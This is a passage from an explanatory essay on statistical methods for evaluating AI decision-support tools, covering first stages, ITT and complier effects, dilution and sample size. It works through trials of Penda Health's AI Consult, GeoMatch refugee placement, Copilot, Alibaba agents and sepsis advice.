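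Their online experiment is a good example of coincidental agreement. In it, 1,083 people each made 25 decisions about hiring invented applicants. The participants knew which job each applicant wanted, and the software knew only the applicant's personality type. One version of the software, called Predictive, gave the best advice possible from personality type alone. Another, called Complementary, left aside the engineering applicants, whom participants already knew to be good, and gave the best advice for the rest.

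Predictive and Complementary influenced participants' decisions about equally, although participants agreed with Predictive more often (80.3% of decisions, versus 74.4% for Complementary). A control group without any software hired about two-thirds of applicants, and Predictive recommended hiring more often than Complementary did, so more of its agreement was coincidental. Based on the control group's hiring rates, coincidental agreement was about 60% for Predictive and 53% for Complementary. Subtracting this from total agreement gives first stages of about 20 and 21 points.

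Predictive and Complementary influenced participants equally, but Complementary helped them more. Participants made the right decision 69.5% of the time without software, 76.2% with Predictive and 81.6% with Complementary. The improvement with Complementary was almost twice as large, and its advice was better suited to the applicants that participants were unsure about.

### AI Consult at Penda Health

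In a study in Kenya, the first stage started near zero and then grew. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, evaluated AI Consult, a tool used at Penda Health's primary care clinics in Nairobi. When a clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis or the medication, the tool sends the record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The reply is green for no concerns, yellow for moderate concerns and red for serious ones. A red reply opens a pop-up that the clinician has to acknowledge, but the clinician may leave the decision unchanged. Clinicians had used an earlier version, which gave advice only on request, in about 60% of visits.

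Penda randomly assigned the new version to half the clinicians in each of 15 clinics, from 30 January to 18 April 2025. After a few departures, 57 clinicians had the tool and 49 did not. The tool ran in silent mode for those without it. Induction lasted until the end of February, with some training at the start, and the main period began on 1 March.

Korom and colleagues report a total of 39,849 visits, but their two groups, 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with the tool, which matches the total, so 20,589 probably has two digits swapped. The difference is too small to affect the results.

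Penda's main measure was the "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's final response on any part of the record was red. If a clinician deals with the problem, the tool rechecks the record and will probably return yellow or green. A visit left in red therefore roughly means that the clinician overrode the alert, although they may not have seen or read it. The denominator is all visits, including those that never had a red alert.

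At the start of the induction period, between 35% and 40% of visits ended with a red alert outstanding, both among clinicians who were supposed to see the alerts and among those who couldn't. Penda checked the red alerts and found them generally sound. Later the rate fell to 20% with the tool and stayed at 40% without it, so the first stage was 20 points. This means 80% of visits with the tool ended with no red alert outstanding, but about 60% would have done so without it.

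To see whether care improved, 108 doctors rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. The table shows the relative reduction in the error rate with the tool compared to without it, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Induction period | Main period |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 16.7% (4.5 to 27.3) | 31.8% (21.9 to 40.5) |
| Investigations | 13.8% (2.7 to 23.6) | 10.3% (1.0 to 18.8) |
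| Diagnosis | 6.4% (−5.6 to 17.1) | 16.0% (6.9 to 24.2) |
| Treatment | 4.3% (−3.0 to 11.1) | 12.7% (6.8 to 18.3) |

In the main period, there was about one fewer visit with a treatment error for every 14 visits. The benefit was small while clinicians left most alerts unresolved and larger once they resolved more of them, as one would expect if the tool works by changing decisions. The reduction in investigation errors didn't fit this pattern, because it was slightly smaller in the main period.

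The evidence that the tool's effect on treatment grew is weaker than it looks. The two confidence intervals overlap, and a rough calculation from them suggests that a difference this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the effect had stayed the same. The evidence that the tool reduced treatment errors in the main period is much stronger.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit from the tool. In follow-up calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients gave no answer. Penda has since started another randomised trial to measure patient outcomes. Visits also took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it.

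### Why fewer alerts stayed unresolved

The fall from almost 40% to 20% looks like clinicians becoming more willing to take advice, which Penda tried to encourage. In the main period, respected colleagues coached clinicians on using the tool, and managers told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how it compared with everyone else's.

But the tool had also changed. During the induction period, Penda staff watched clinicians at work and found that replies often arrived too late because the system slowed down when many clinicians used it at once. Penda's engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds, and Penda also adjusted which problems set off a red alert. Some early alerts that clinicians seemed to ignore had probably reached them after the patient had left for the pharmacy, or not at all. In one case early in the induction period, the tool issued several red alerts recommending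 oxygen and another breathing check for an infant, who died. Nobody knows whether the clinician saw the alerts, because the tool did not yet display them reliably or record who acknowledged them.

OpenAI attributes the fall to the coaching and related efforts, and says the early overrides happened because clinicians didn't know how important red alerts were. Korom and colleagues credit both the coaching and the work on reliability, which fits the evidence better. No group had the faster tool without the coaching, so the study can't separate their effects. Random assignment supports the comparison between clinicians with and without the tool, but the comparison between the two periods is only before-and-after.

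Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid errors before any alert appeared. The share of their visits in which the first reply on at least one part of the record was red fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed between 45% and 50% for clinicians without the tool. A clinician who remembers last week's alert and gets today's prescription right has no alert to follow, but the left-in-red rate falls just as if the clinician had followed one.

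Clinicians without the tool had a first red reply in about 47% of visits and left 40% in red, a ratio of about 85%. In the group with the tool, 35% of visits had a first red reply, so the same ratio would have left about 30% in red. The actual figure was 20%. By this rough estimate, half of the 20-point first stage came from errors that clinicians had stopped making and half from alerts they acted on. The split is approximate because a visit's first red reply can be about one part of the record and its last about another. All 20 points are influence, since clinicians without the tool did not improve in this way, but perhaps only 10 are compliance with an alert.

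Treatment errors fell by 18.0% in visits with a red alert about treatment, compared with 12.7% in all visits, but learning also makes this larger reduction harder to interpret. Clinicians who had learned from the tool set off fewer alerts, so the remaining visits with alerts may have been harder or may have belonged to the clinicians who learned least. Random assignment therefore no longer ensures that the two groups' visits with alerts are comparable, as it does for all visits.

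Part of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. Missing information could trigger a red alert, so a clinician who knew that managers were tracking these alerts could clear some of them by writing more. By the end of the study, the median clinical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without, and the doctors who counted errors saw only the written record. Fuller notes can't be the whole explanation, because clinicians with the tool also prescribed inappropriate medicines less often.

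Resolving an alert does not always improve care, either. The doctors found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits where the last reply about treatment was red and in 33.6% where it was green, so red treatment alerts were associated with worse care. For investigations, the error rates were similar, at 29.4% after a red reply and 30.7% after a green one, so overriding red alerts about investigations may not have made care worse.

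OpenAI had a stake in the result. It made the underlying model, paid for the study, advised on the tool's further development, chose the doctors who rated the records, and took part in the analysis and the writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there, and ten worked at Penda. The raters did not know who had the tool, which largely protects the error counts from bias, but there is no such protection for the researchers' explanation of why clinicians began to resolve more alerts. The researchers published their analysis code but not the patient data.

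## How non-adoption shrinks the measured effect

Suppose that in the invented employment office, each decision the software changes raises a jobseeker's chance of being in work a year later by 20 percentage points, and the software changes 10% of decisions. The office compares its two groups of 1,000 jobseekers and finds a difference of only 2 points, because the average includes the jobseekers whose decisions stayed the same.

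| Type of case | Cases per 1,000 | In work if recommendation hidden | In work if recommendation shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees anyway | 600 | 300 | 300 |
| Complier | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Never follows | 300 | 120 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 460 | 480 |

The general rule follows from the types of case. Define the gain in a case as the outcome after the recommended decision minus the outcome after the opposite decision. In a complier case, showing the recommendation replaces the opposite decision with the recommended one and so adds the gain. In a case that moves away, it does the reverse and subtracts the gain. In the other two types the decision is the same either way. The outcome is then the same too, provided that showing the recommendation affects the jobseeker only through the decision, which is the exclusion restriction. Averaging over all cases gives:

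ITT effect = (share of compliers × their average gain) − (share that move away × their average gain)

Under monotonicity no case moves away, so the second term is zero and the share of compliers equals the first stage. This leaves:

ITT effect = first stage × effect among compliers

In the office, that is 0.10 × 20 = 2 points. Evaluators can recover the 20 points by dividing the ITT effect by the first stage. Economists call the result the local average treatment effect (LATE), and medical statisticians call it the complier average causal effect (CACE). Słoczyński, Sun and Uysal (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Instrumental Variables Methods with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, list two further conditions for this division. Assignment must be as good as random, which a randomised trial ensures, and it must change what at least some people do, which evaluators can check in the first stage.

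The ITT effect measures what deployment achieved, which was 20 more people in work per 1,000 cases. The office can weigh that gain against the cost of the software. The effect among compliers counts the same 20 people but divides them by the 100 cases in which the software changed the decision. If the ITT effect is small and the effect among compliers is large, the office has a reason to get more of the advice followed. If both are small, more compliance probably won't help much.

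Caseworkers already make the recommended decision in 60% of cases without help, so full compliance would change only 40% of decisions. It would improve results across the office by 8 points, not 20, if the 300 cases where caseworkers resist the advice would gain as much as the compliers. They might gain less, since the caseworker may have had a good reason to resist. On the equal-gain assumption, the cases where caseworkers would have agreed anyway lower the effect from 20 points to 8, and refusal lowers it from 8 to 2. Training or a better display could recover only the 6 points lost to refusal.

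### Dividing by the wrong rate

Caseworkers made the recommended decision in 700 cases, or 70% of the total, but the software changed the decision in only 100 of them. The gain was 20 points in each of those 100 cases and zero in the other 600. A manager who knows the 70% figure might divide the measured effect of 2 points by 0.70 and conclude that following the software adds 2.9 points. That is the average gain across all 700 cases, and a seventh of the gain in cases where the software changed the decision.

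Dividing by the treatment group's rate is correct in many trials, so it is easy to misapply. If only the treatment group can get a drug or open a tool, the share of that group who use it is the first stage. But people can make the recommended decision without any software. In the kidney-disease trial by Samal and colleagues, showing the alert raised the share of patients treated as recommended from 34.6% to 49.9%. The correct divisor for an effect on those patients' health is the difference, 0.153. Dividing by 0.499 would make the effect of changing a patient's treatment look less than a third of its real size.

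A subtler error is to divide the ITT effect by the first stage within each group and then average the results. Suppose the office has two branches of equal size. The software changes 15% of decisions in the north branch, with a gain of 24 points in each, and 5% in the south, with a gain of 8 points in each. The ITT effects are 3.6 and 0.4 points, which average 2. The first stages average 10%, so the effect among compliers is again 20 points. The simple average of 24 and 8 is 16, which is too low because three quarters of the compliers are in the north.

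Standard regression software can introduce a similar distortion when the chance of being assigned the treatment differs between groups. Słoczyński and colleagues show that the usual method gives extra weight to groups where that chance is close to 50%. They reanalyse a 2008 lottery in Oregon that let some low-income adults apply for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme. Across 23,441 people, coverage led to about one more outpatient visit in six months with either weighting. Among the 58 people in three-person households, the estimate was 4.0 extra visits when every complier counted equally and 2.8 with the usual method. That gap comes entirely from the weighting, though with only 58 people neither estimate means much by itself.

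### Software that sends alerts

Some software gives advice only in certain cases, which adds another factor:

ITT effect = share of cases with an alert × share of alerts that change the decision × effect of the change

In the version of the office where recommendations arrive by inbox, the software sent messages about 20 of 100 jobseekers, and one of those 20 messages changed a decision. If that change raises the jobseeker's chance of being in work by 20 percentage points, the ITT effect is 0.20 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.2 percentage points, or two more people in work per 1,000 jobseekers.

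A tool that looks for rare dangers can be very good and still have almost no effect on a hospital's averages. Suppose an alert fires for 1% of admissions, one alert in four changes the treatment, and each change lowers the patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points. Overall mortality then falls by 0.025 percentage points, or one death per 4,000 admissions. An ordinary trial would not detect this, but few hospital managers would want to give up the tool.

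Evaluators can avoid some of this dilution by comparing only the cases with an alert, using silent mode to find them in the control group. In the inbox example, the effect among alerted cases is 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, five times the effect among all cases. The number of cases a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so this comparison would need a twenty-fifth as many cases as a comparison of all cases. Only a fifth of cases have an alert, so the office would have to enrol a fifth as many jobseekers.

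A comparison limited to cases that set off an alert fails if seeing alerts changes which later cases set one off, as happened at Penda Health. It also misses any harm to people whose files the caseworker checked less carefully because no alert appeared.

### The cost in sample size

Halving the first stage halves the ITT effect, and a trial needs four times as many cases to detect an effect half as large. The required number therefore grows with one over the square of the first stage. For the usual standard, an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the 5% significance level, the number of cases in each group is roughly:

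15.7 × variance of the outcome ÷ (first stage × effect among compliers)²

For a yes-or-no outcome that happens about half the time, the variance is 0.25. With an effect among compliers of 20 points, this gives:

| First stage | Cases needed per group | Compared with a first stage of 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98 | 1 |
| 50% | 392 | 4 times |
| 30% | 1,090 | 11 times |
| 10% | 9,800 | 100 times |

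The employment office has 1,000 cases per group and needs nearly ten times that to detect the effect reliably. Its estimate of 2 points has a 95% confidence interval from about −2.4 to 6.4, and a trial of this size would detect the effect only about one time in seven. Most offices running this trial would report no significant effect from the software, even though every changed decision brought a large gain.

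Dividing by the first stage doesn't solve the problem, because it scales up the confidence interval along with the estimate. The office would estimate an effect of 20 points among compliers, with an interval from about −24 to 64 that doesn't account for uncertainty in the first stage.

Confusing agreement with influence causes an even larger error when planning a trial than when analysing one. A planner who used the 70% agreement rate as the first stage would calculate that 200 cases per group were enough, when the trial would actually need 49 times as many.

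Raising the first stage may cost less than recruiting more cases. Raising it from 10% to 20% cuts the required number of cases by three quarters, if the additional changed decisions bring the same gain. Evaluators can sometimes do this by fixing slow software or showing the recommendation earlier. If they do it with intensive coaching, though, the trial measures the combined effect of the software and the coaching, and an office that buys only the software may see less benefit.

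### A trial with little dilution: placing refugees in Switzerland

In a recent Swiss trial, almost everyone followed the recommendations. *AI-based matching improves refugee employment in a double-blind randomized trial* (Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues, 2026) tested GeoMatch, a system that recommends which of Switzerland's 26 cantons a refugee or refugee family should live in. GeoMatch uses characteristics such as age, sex, nationality and native language to predict how much of the next three years each adult would spend employed in each canton. It then picks cantons that raise total predicted employment within the official quotas. A placement officer at the State Secretariat for Migration sees the recommended canton and can accept or override it.

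Between January 2020 and June 2023, a computer randomly assigned each eligible case to treatment or control. The recommended canton was GeoMatch's choice for treatment cases and, for control cases, was drawn at random from the places open under the quotas, which approximates how the agency normally distributes such cases. Both kinds of recommendation appeared on the same screen in the same format, and neither officers nor refugees knew which kind they had. An officer who distrusted algorithms therefore couldn't selectively override GeoMatch's recommendations.

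The two groups also had identical but separate quotas for each canton and each main nationality. With a shared pool, GeoMatch could have filled the best places first and left the control group with worse ones, which would have exaggerated its advantage. Separate quotas prevented this and kept the share of cases going to each canton almost equal between the groups. Since GeoMatch couldn't send more people to cantons with plenty of jobs, any gain had to come from a better match between refugees and cantons.

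The main analysis covers 2,000 cases with 2,156 adults. In the control group, adults were employed for an average of 22.3% of the months in their first three years. Assignment to GeoMatch raised this by 2.19 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 4.33). In the treatment group, 96.5% of cases were placed in GeoMatch's canton, compared with 8.5% in the control group, a first-stage difference of about 88 points. Dividing the ITT effect by this difference gives an effect among compliers of 2.49 points (0.05 to 4.93), which is only slightly larger.

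The evidence for a benefit over the whole period is not strong. The interval only just excludes zero, and when Bansak and colleagues count individuals instead of cases, it runs from −0.10 to 4.01. The share of cases with at least one adult in work at the end of the three years shows a clearer increase, of 5.2 points (1.1 to 9.2) from 47.7%, but this measure wasn't in the registered analysis plan.

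#### How officers departed from the recommendations

Officers placed cases in the canton shown on their screen 96.5% of the time in the treatment group and 97.3% in the control group. They could record why they overrode a recommendation, and many of the reasons were family ties, legal rules on reuniting families, or medical needs that only a particular canton could meet. An officer would probably have sent such a case to the same canton whatever the computer recommended.

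The first stage falls 12 points short of 100. Overrides account for only 3.5 of those points, and the other 8.5 come from control cases that were randomly assigned to the canton GeoMatch would have chosen. This is about what one would expect by chance, because two independent draws from the official quotas (17.9% of cases for Zürich, 11.8% for Bern and 0.2% for the smallest canton) match about 8% of the time.

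With 26 possible answers, coincidental agreement is far rarer than in the employment office, where every decision is yes or no. The officers also had little basis for disagreeing with the recommendation. They worked from records, did not meet the refugees, and normally distributed these cases by quota without trying to predict who would find work where.

The selection of cases also helped keep compliance high. The trial took only "free" cases, which the agency could legally send anywhere. These made up about a third of placements under the fast-track asylum procedure. Most of the other cases were excluded because of family reunification or medical needs. Officers would have had good reason to override far more often if the trial had included every case. The 97% figure therefore applies to cases chosen partly because nobody expected much objection.

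If officers had been less willing, the trial would probably have failed to detect an effect. With a first stage of 50 points and the same effect among compliers, the ITT effect would have been about 1.2 points (confidence interval roughly −0.9 to 3.4), and the agency might have abandoned a system that worked. The trial would have needed about 6,200 cases to have its original chance of detecting an effect.

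#### What the high first stage rules out

Compliance was too high to explain the disappointing parts of the results. For cases placed in 2020 and 2021, the effect was indistinguishable from zero. For those placed in 2022 and 2023, the ITT effect was 3.90 points and the effect among compliers was 4.59. The first stage in the later group was 87.4 points, almost the same as in the whole trial. Bansak and colleagues think the pandemic explains the earlier result, because GeoMatch had learned from pre-pandemic data and its rankings of cantons barely predicted who found work in 2020 and 2021. This is plausible, but they hadn't planned the comparison in advance, and the difference between the periods is statistically significant only after adjusting for the refugees' characteristics.

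An earlier test of the method on Swiss records predicted that it would raise employment in the third year from 15% to 26%, a gain of 11 percentage points. In the trial, the share employed three years after placement rose by 4.6 points. Correcting for the officers' overrides would add only about 0.2 points, so most of the gap must have other causes. The earlier test had no quotas by nationality, so the algorithm could send people to cantons where their language or community gave them an advantage. It also placed a whole year's arrivals at once, whereas the real system had to place each case before knowing who would come next. The two tests also covered different refugees, so the difference between their results is not an exact measure of the lost gain.

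### Use of a tool: Copilot and Alibaba

When a tool makes no single recommendation to follow or reject, the formula still works if we substitute use of the tool for the recommended decision. A complier is then a worker who uses the tool if given access and doesn't otherwise.

In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues analysed an experiment that gave half of about 6,000 workers access to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.4 hours a week, while workers who used Copilot saved 3 hours, a quarter of their email time. The ratio of the two figures implies that access raised the share of workers using Copilot (the first stage) by a little under 50 percentage points.

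A company deciding whether to buy Copilot for everyone should use the 1.4-hour estimate, because it will also be paying for licences that people ignore. If it can take those licences back, the 3-hour estimate is closer to what each remaining licence would save. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* describes the larger estimate as the effect on early adopters who made the tool part of their weekly work. Their colleagues might save less if persuaded to use it, perhaps because they get little email.

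The estimated saving per user also depends on who counts as a user. Later analyses of the experiment estimated a saving of 1.3 hours from access to Copilot and 3.6 hours from regular use. The estimate falls to about two hours per user when it counts everyone who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment, who made up 80% of those with access. The 3.6-hour estimate may be too high because dividing by regular use attributes any time that occasional users saved to regular users.

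The Alibaba experiment, with 5,940 customer-service agents, shows the same relation on several outcomes. On an average day, an agent with access used the assistant's drafts in 28.7% of chats. The effect of use in the table compares using the drafts in all chats with using them in none.

| Outcome | Effect of access (ITT) | First stage | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the customer's problem | −7.9% | 25.4 points | −27.6% |
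| Length of chat | −1.1% | 25.4 points | −4.1% |
| Customer rating, from 1 to 5 | +0.042 | 22.8 points | +0.184 |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 | −1.2 points | 22.8 points | −5.4 points |
| Customer returned with same problem within three days | 0.0 points | 25.4 points | 0.0 points |

For ratings, 0.228 × 0.184 = 0.042, which matches the formula. The percentages for time don't multiply this way because the researchers worked with logarithms, where 0.254 × −0.323 = −0.082. Here −0.323 converts to a fall of 27.6%, and −0.082 to a fall of 7.9%.

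The effects of use are about four times the effects of access, but estimating them requires some extrapolation. Few agents used a draft in every chat, so the 27.6% estimate depends on the assumption that going from half of chats to all of them helps as much as going from none to half. Alibaba's managers could be more confident in the 7.9% effect of giving agents the assistant and letting them use it as they liked.

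Low use can't explain the null result in the last row. Dividing zero by the first stage still gives zero, but it widens the confidence interval from about 0.4 points either side of zero for access to about 1.8 points for use. Even constant use of the drafts therefore probably wouldn't have cut the share of chats that led to a repeat contact, about 38%, by more than 2 points. *Generative AI in Action* offers the explanation that the assistant gave agents no new powers to solve problems, and company rules still determined what they could offer.

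Dilution can also distort comparisons between groups of workers. The researchers sorted agents into fifths by their ratings before the experiment. Access to the drafts raised ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and reduced them by 0.28 in the highest, so the gain for the weakest agents looks almost three times the loss for the best. But the weakest agents used the drafts in 39.3% of chats, and the best in only 18.3%. The effects per unit of use were much closer in size, at +2.14 and −1.51. If Alibaba had pressed its best agents to use the drafts as often as the weakest did, their ratings might have fallen by about twice as much.

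Some of the apparent gain among the weakest agents, and some of the loss among the best, may be due to chance. Agents with very low ratings in one month tend to do better in the next, with or without AI, because some of them were unlucky. Comparing them with equally low-rated agents in the control group should remove that part of the rise. Yet the estimated gain for the weakest agents (0.81 points) almost equals the total rise in their ratings from before the experiment (0.80), which would mean that similar agents without the assistant did not improve at all.

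## When correcting for compliance gives a wrong answer

Dividing the ITT effect by the first stage gives the effect among compliers only if the exclusion restriction and monotonicity hold. A tempting shortcut, which needs no division or control group, is to compare cases where users followed the advice with cases where they didn't.

Suppose the training course at the invented employment office makes no difference to anyone's chance of finding work. Of the 1,000 jobseekers whose caseworkers see the recommendation, 600 are easy cases with a 70% chance of being in work a year later, and 400 are hard cases with a 30% chance. Caseworkers follow the recommendation in 90% of the easy cases and 40% of the hard ones.

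| Type of jobseeker | Followed | In work | Not followed | In work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 540 | 378 (70%) | 60 | 42 (70%) |
| Hard | 160 | 48 (30%) | 240 | 72 (30%) |
| All | 700 | 426 (61%) | 300 | 114 (38%) |

Following the software seems to add 23 percentage points, although the true effect is zero. In the version of the office where each changed decision adds 20 points, the shortcut gives 51% in work against 40%, a gap of 11 points. The ITT effect is 2 points and the effect among compliers is 20 points, so the gap matches neither.

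In the table, analyzing easy and hard cases separately removes the error. Real offices rarely label cases this clearly. A caseworker may learn in an interview that a client is caring for a sick parent and override the software for that reason without writing it down.

*Guidelines for estimating causal effects in pragmatic randomized trials* (Murray, Swanson and Hernán, 2019), which addresses the same problem in medicine, recommends that trials report the per-protocol effect alongside the ITT effect. The per-protocol effect is the effect of receiving the assigned treatment as the protocol specifies. Random assignment doesn't guarantee a valid estimate of this effect, so researchers generally have to record the factors that predict both adherence and the outcome, and adjust for them. In a large trial of hormone therapy, assignment to the hormones raised the rate of breast cancer by 25%, while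 the estimated increase under continued use was 68%. Only 58% of the women assigned to the hormones were still taking them after six years.

Murray and colleagues also insist on defining adherence before measuring it. In a trial of a heart drug, the protocol told patients to stop if they developed kidney problems or low blood pressure, so patients who stopped for those reasons were still adhering to it. An employment office could likewise list acceptable reasons for overriding a recommendation and count those overrides as compliance with its policy.

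### Closer followers in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) reports both a causal effect and a comparison between agents who followed the AI's suggestions more and less closely, which readers can easily confuse. The study covered 5,172 customer-support agents at a large software company. An AI assistant suggested replies during chats, and agents could use, edit or ignore them. The company introduced it mainly between autumn 2020 and winter 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the size of the gains is weak evidence about current systems.

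Agents got access at different times, which let the researchers compare each agent's change in performance with that of colleagues who didn't yet have the assistant. Access raised problems resolved per hour by 15%. Managers decided who went first, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. But productivity jumped in the first month of access, and most other ways of estimating the effect gave similar or larger gains, so 15% is a reasonable estimate of the effect of access.

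Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, and the middle half of the monthly rates lay between 23% and 50%. Following a suggestion meant copying it or typing something very similar. The researchers sorted agents into fifths by how often they followed suggestions in their first month. Productivity rose by 10% in the lowest fifth and by close to 25% in the highest.

These two figures don't show that the lowest fifth would gain 25% by following more suggestions. The researchers compared agents with their own earlier performance, which removes lasting differences in ability, but some agents may follow more because they have more to gain. For example, agents with less than three months in the job initially followed 37% of suggestions, compared with 30% for those with over a year. The new agents also gained the most from the assistant, while those with over a year had no measurable gain.

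Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem and offer a partial answer. Agents who at first ignored most suggestions followed more of them in later months, as one would expect if they found the suggestions useful. However, the most skilled agents also followed more over time, although the assistant slightly lowered their resolution rate and customer satisfaction. People may follow advice more often because it saves effort, so a rising adherence rate is poor evidence that the advice improves their work.

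### Advice that works without being followed

Dividing the 15% productivity gain by the 38% adherence rate, to estimate a 39% gain from following every suggestion, assumes that suggestions help only when agents follow them. Part of the 15% seems to come from what agents had already learned, and the division wrongly counts it as an effect of the suggestions they followed that day. When the assistant was down, agents still handled chats faster than they had before getting access. This improvement grew with months of exposure, and it appeared among agents who had followed suggestions closely but not among those who had mostly ignored them. The outage estimates are noisy, because outages were rare and may have coincided with unusual chats.

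This violates the exclusion restriction. If showing the advice has a direct effect on outcomes, apart from any decision it changes to the recommended one, the formula from the previous section gains a term:

ITT effect = first stage × effect among compliers + direct effect

Dividing by the first stage then gives:

effect among compliers + (direct effect ÷ first stage)

A small direct effect therefore causes a large error when the first stage is small. Suppose reading the recommendation takes time that caseworkers would have spent talking to jobseekers, and this lowers every jobseeker's chance of work by 1 percentage point. The ITT effect falls from 2 points to 1, and dividing it by the first stage of 0.10 gives 10 points instead of the correct 20. If the recommendation instead makes caseworkers reread the file, and this raises every jobseeker's chance by 1 point, the same division gives 30.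 With a first stage of 88 points, as in the Swiss refugee trial, a 1-point direct effect would change the answer by only 1.1 points.

The Swiss trial also made a direct effect unlikely. Officers in both groups saw a recommended canton, so any time spent reading it, or any second thoughts it prompted, affected both groups alike. Most trials of decision support instead compare a recommendation with no recommendation. Murray and colleagues point out that when people know what they have been assigned, the ITT effect includes every change in behaviour that the assignment causes. It may then differ from zero even if the treatment itself does nothing.

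#### Sepsis treatment with poor advice

An experiment on sepsis treatment shows how much AI advice may affect physicians' decisions even when they don't follow it. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six difficult written cases each, based on real patients. For each case, the physician chose one of 14 to 16 plans combining fluids with drugs that raise blood pressure. Five experts had already rated every plan without seeing the AI's output, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the top rating. Each physician saw AI advice on all but one randomly chosen case.

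The AI generally performed well on past records but worse on complex patients, and the researchers deliberately chose such patients. Physicians who saw a single recommended treatment made the optimal choice 56.3% of the time. If they had always followed the recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. Physicians without advice chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and the 9-point difference between the two groups was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

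Physicians chose exactly the recommended plan in 26.8% of cases when they saw the recommendation and in 8.0% when they didn't, a difference (the first stage) of 18.8 points. Dividing the 9.2-point gain in optimal choices by 0.188 gives an estimate that following the recommendation raised the chance of an optimal choice by 49 points. That is hard to believe, because the recommendations were optimal less than a third of the time.

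A rough calculation suggests that following the recommendation explains only part of the 9-point gain. Physicians were not significantly more likely to follow good recommendations than poor ones, so about 31.8% of the switches to the recommended plan would have led to an optimal choice. Even if every physician who switched would otherwise have chosen badly, switching could have raised the share of optimal choices by only 0.188 × 31.8 = 6 points. If those physicians would have done as well as average on their own, switching would have lowered it by about 3 points. The 9-point gain is too uncertain for this calculation to prove anything, but the recommendation may also have helped in some other way.

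Sivaraman and colleagues think physicians adapted the poor recommendations. When the advice was poor, physicians who saw it chose a neighbouring plan (one step away in either fluids or drugs) 38.8% of the time, compared with 25.5% for physicians without advice (p = 0.09). When the advice was good, they chose neighbouring plans much less often than unaided physicians. The two shifts cancelled out, so the overall share of neighbouring plans was 33% with or without advice. An evaluator who recorded only "followed" or "not followed" would have counted every adapted plan as an override.

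When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were also optimal far more often than plans further away. This is weaker evidence that adapting helped, because it compares physicians by what they chose, and the result depends partly on where the best plans lay.

Some physicians described taking a second look. One wrote, "I felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision." But only seven of the 158 who left comments said that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of those seven had seen a single recommendation. Physicians given the other two forms of advice, a list of options to consider or a list of options to avoid, did no better than unaided physicians. Any benefit from a second look may therefore depend on how the software presents its advice.

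#### Looking for a direct effect

Evaluators can't prove that the exclusion restriction holds, but they can test it in cases where the recommendation can't change the decision. Suppose the law requires caseworkers to send some jobseekers to the training course, and the computer still shows the recommendation in a random half of those jobseekers' files. If the jobseekers whose files show it do better or worse than the others by more than chance would explain, the recommendation must have affected them in some way other than through the training decision, such as by changing the caseworker's time or attention.

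A null result in this test would ease concerns about lost time, which probably affects all cases. It would be less reassuring about second looks, because a caseworker has little reason to reconsider a decision already fixed by law.

### Users who move away from the advice

Monotonicity fails if a user does the opposite of what the software recommends. Suppose some of the office's caseworkers resent the software, and showing its recommendation moves 20% of decisions to the recommended option and 10% away from it. The first stage is still 10 points. The recommended option is worth 10 percentage points to the jobseeker in the first set of cases and 20 in the second, so the ITT effect is 0.20 × 10 − 0.10 × 20 = 0. The office would conclude that the advice was worthless, although it was good in both sets of cases.

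If the recommended decision had been worth 15 points in both sets, the ITT effect would have been 1.5 points, and dividing by 0.10 would have given the correct 15. Defiance distorts the correction only when the defied cases differ from the others in how much they gain from the recommended decision. This could easily happen if, for instance, the most resentful caseworkers are also the most experienced and handle the most difficult clients.

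Because the office randomises by case, it can calculate a first stage for each caseworker. Suppose one caseworker makes the recommended decision in 30 of 50 cases when the software hides the recommendation and in 15 of 50 when the software shows it. A drop this large would rarely happen by chance for any one caseworker, but in an office with a hundred caseworkers, a few will show sizeable drops by chance.

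This check also misses people who defy the software in some cases but comply in more of them. A caseworker who follows most recommendations but refuses on principle to let a computer send anyone over 60 to training still has a positive first stage overall. Calculating the first stage by type of client as well as by caseworker might reveal the pattern, if there are enough cases.

#### A placement officer who chooses a third option

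In the refugee trial, a placement officer would violate monotonicity by rejecting GeoMatch's canton when the screen showed it but choosing that same canton when the screen showed a different one. This would be strange behavior, and it can't have been common, because it requires an override in the control group, and those were rare.

Another kind of override is more plausible. Suppose GeoMatch recommends Bern for a family, but the officer rejects it and picks Geneva. In the control group, the screen would have shown Zürich and the officer would have accepted it. Monotonicity holds, because the family doesn't go to Bern in either case. But the correction treats the family as unaffected by the assignment, even though the assignment moved it from Zürich to Geneva. The exclusion restriction fails because "not in GeoMatch's canton" covers 25 different places.

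This problem matters little in Bansak and colleagues' study of GeoMatch, since officers overrode only 3.5% of its recommendations. Even if each override had changed a family's employment by 10 percentage points, the ITT estimate would have moved by 0.35 points. In a trial where users override half the recommendations and have many alternatives, the same problem could make the corrected estimate badly wrong.

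#### A check on both assumptions

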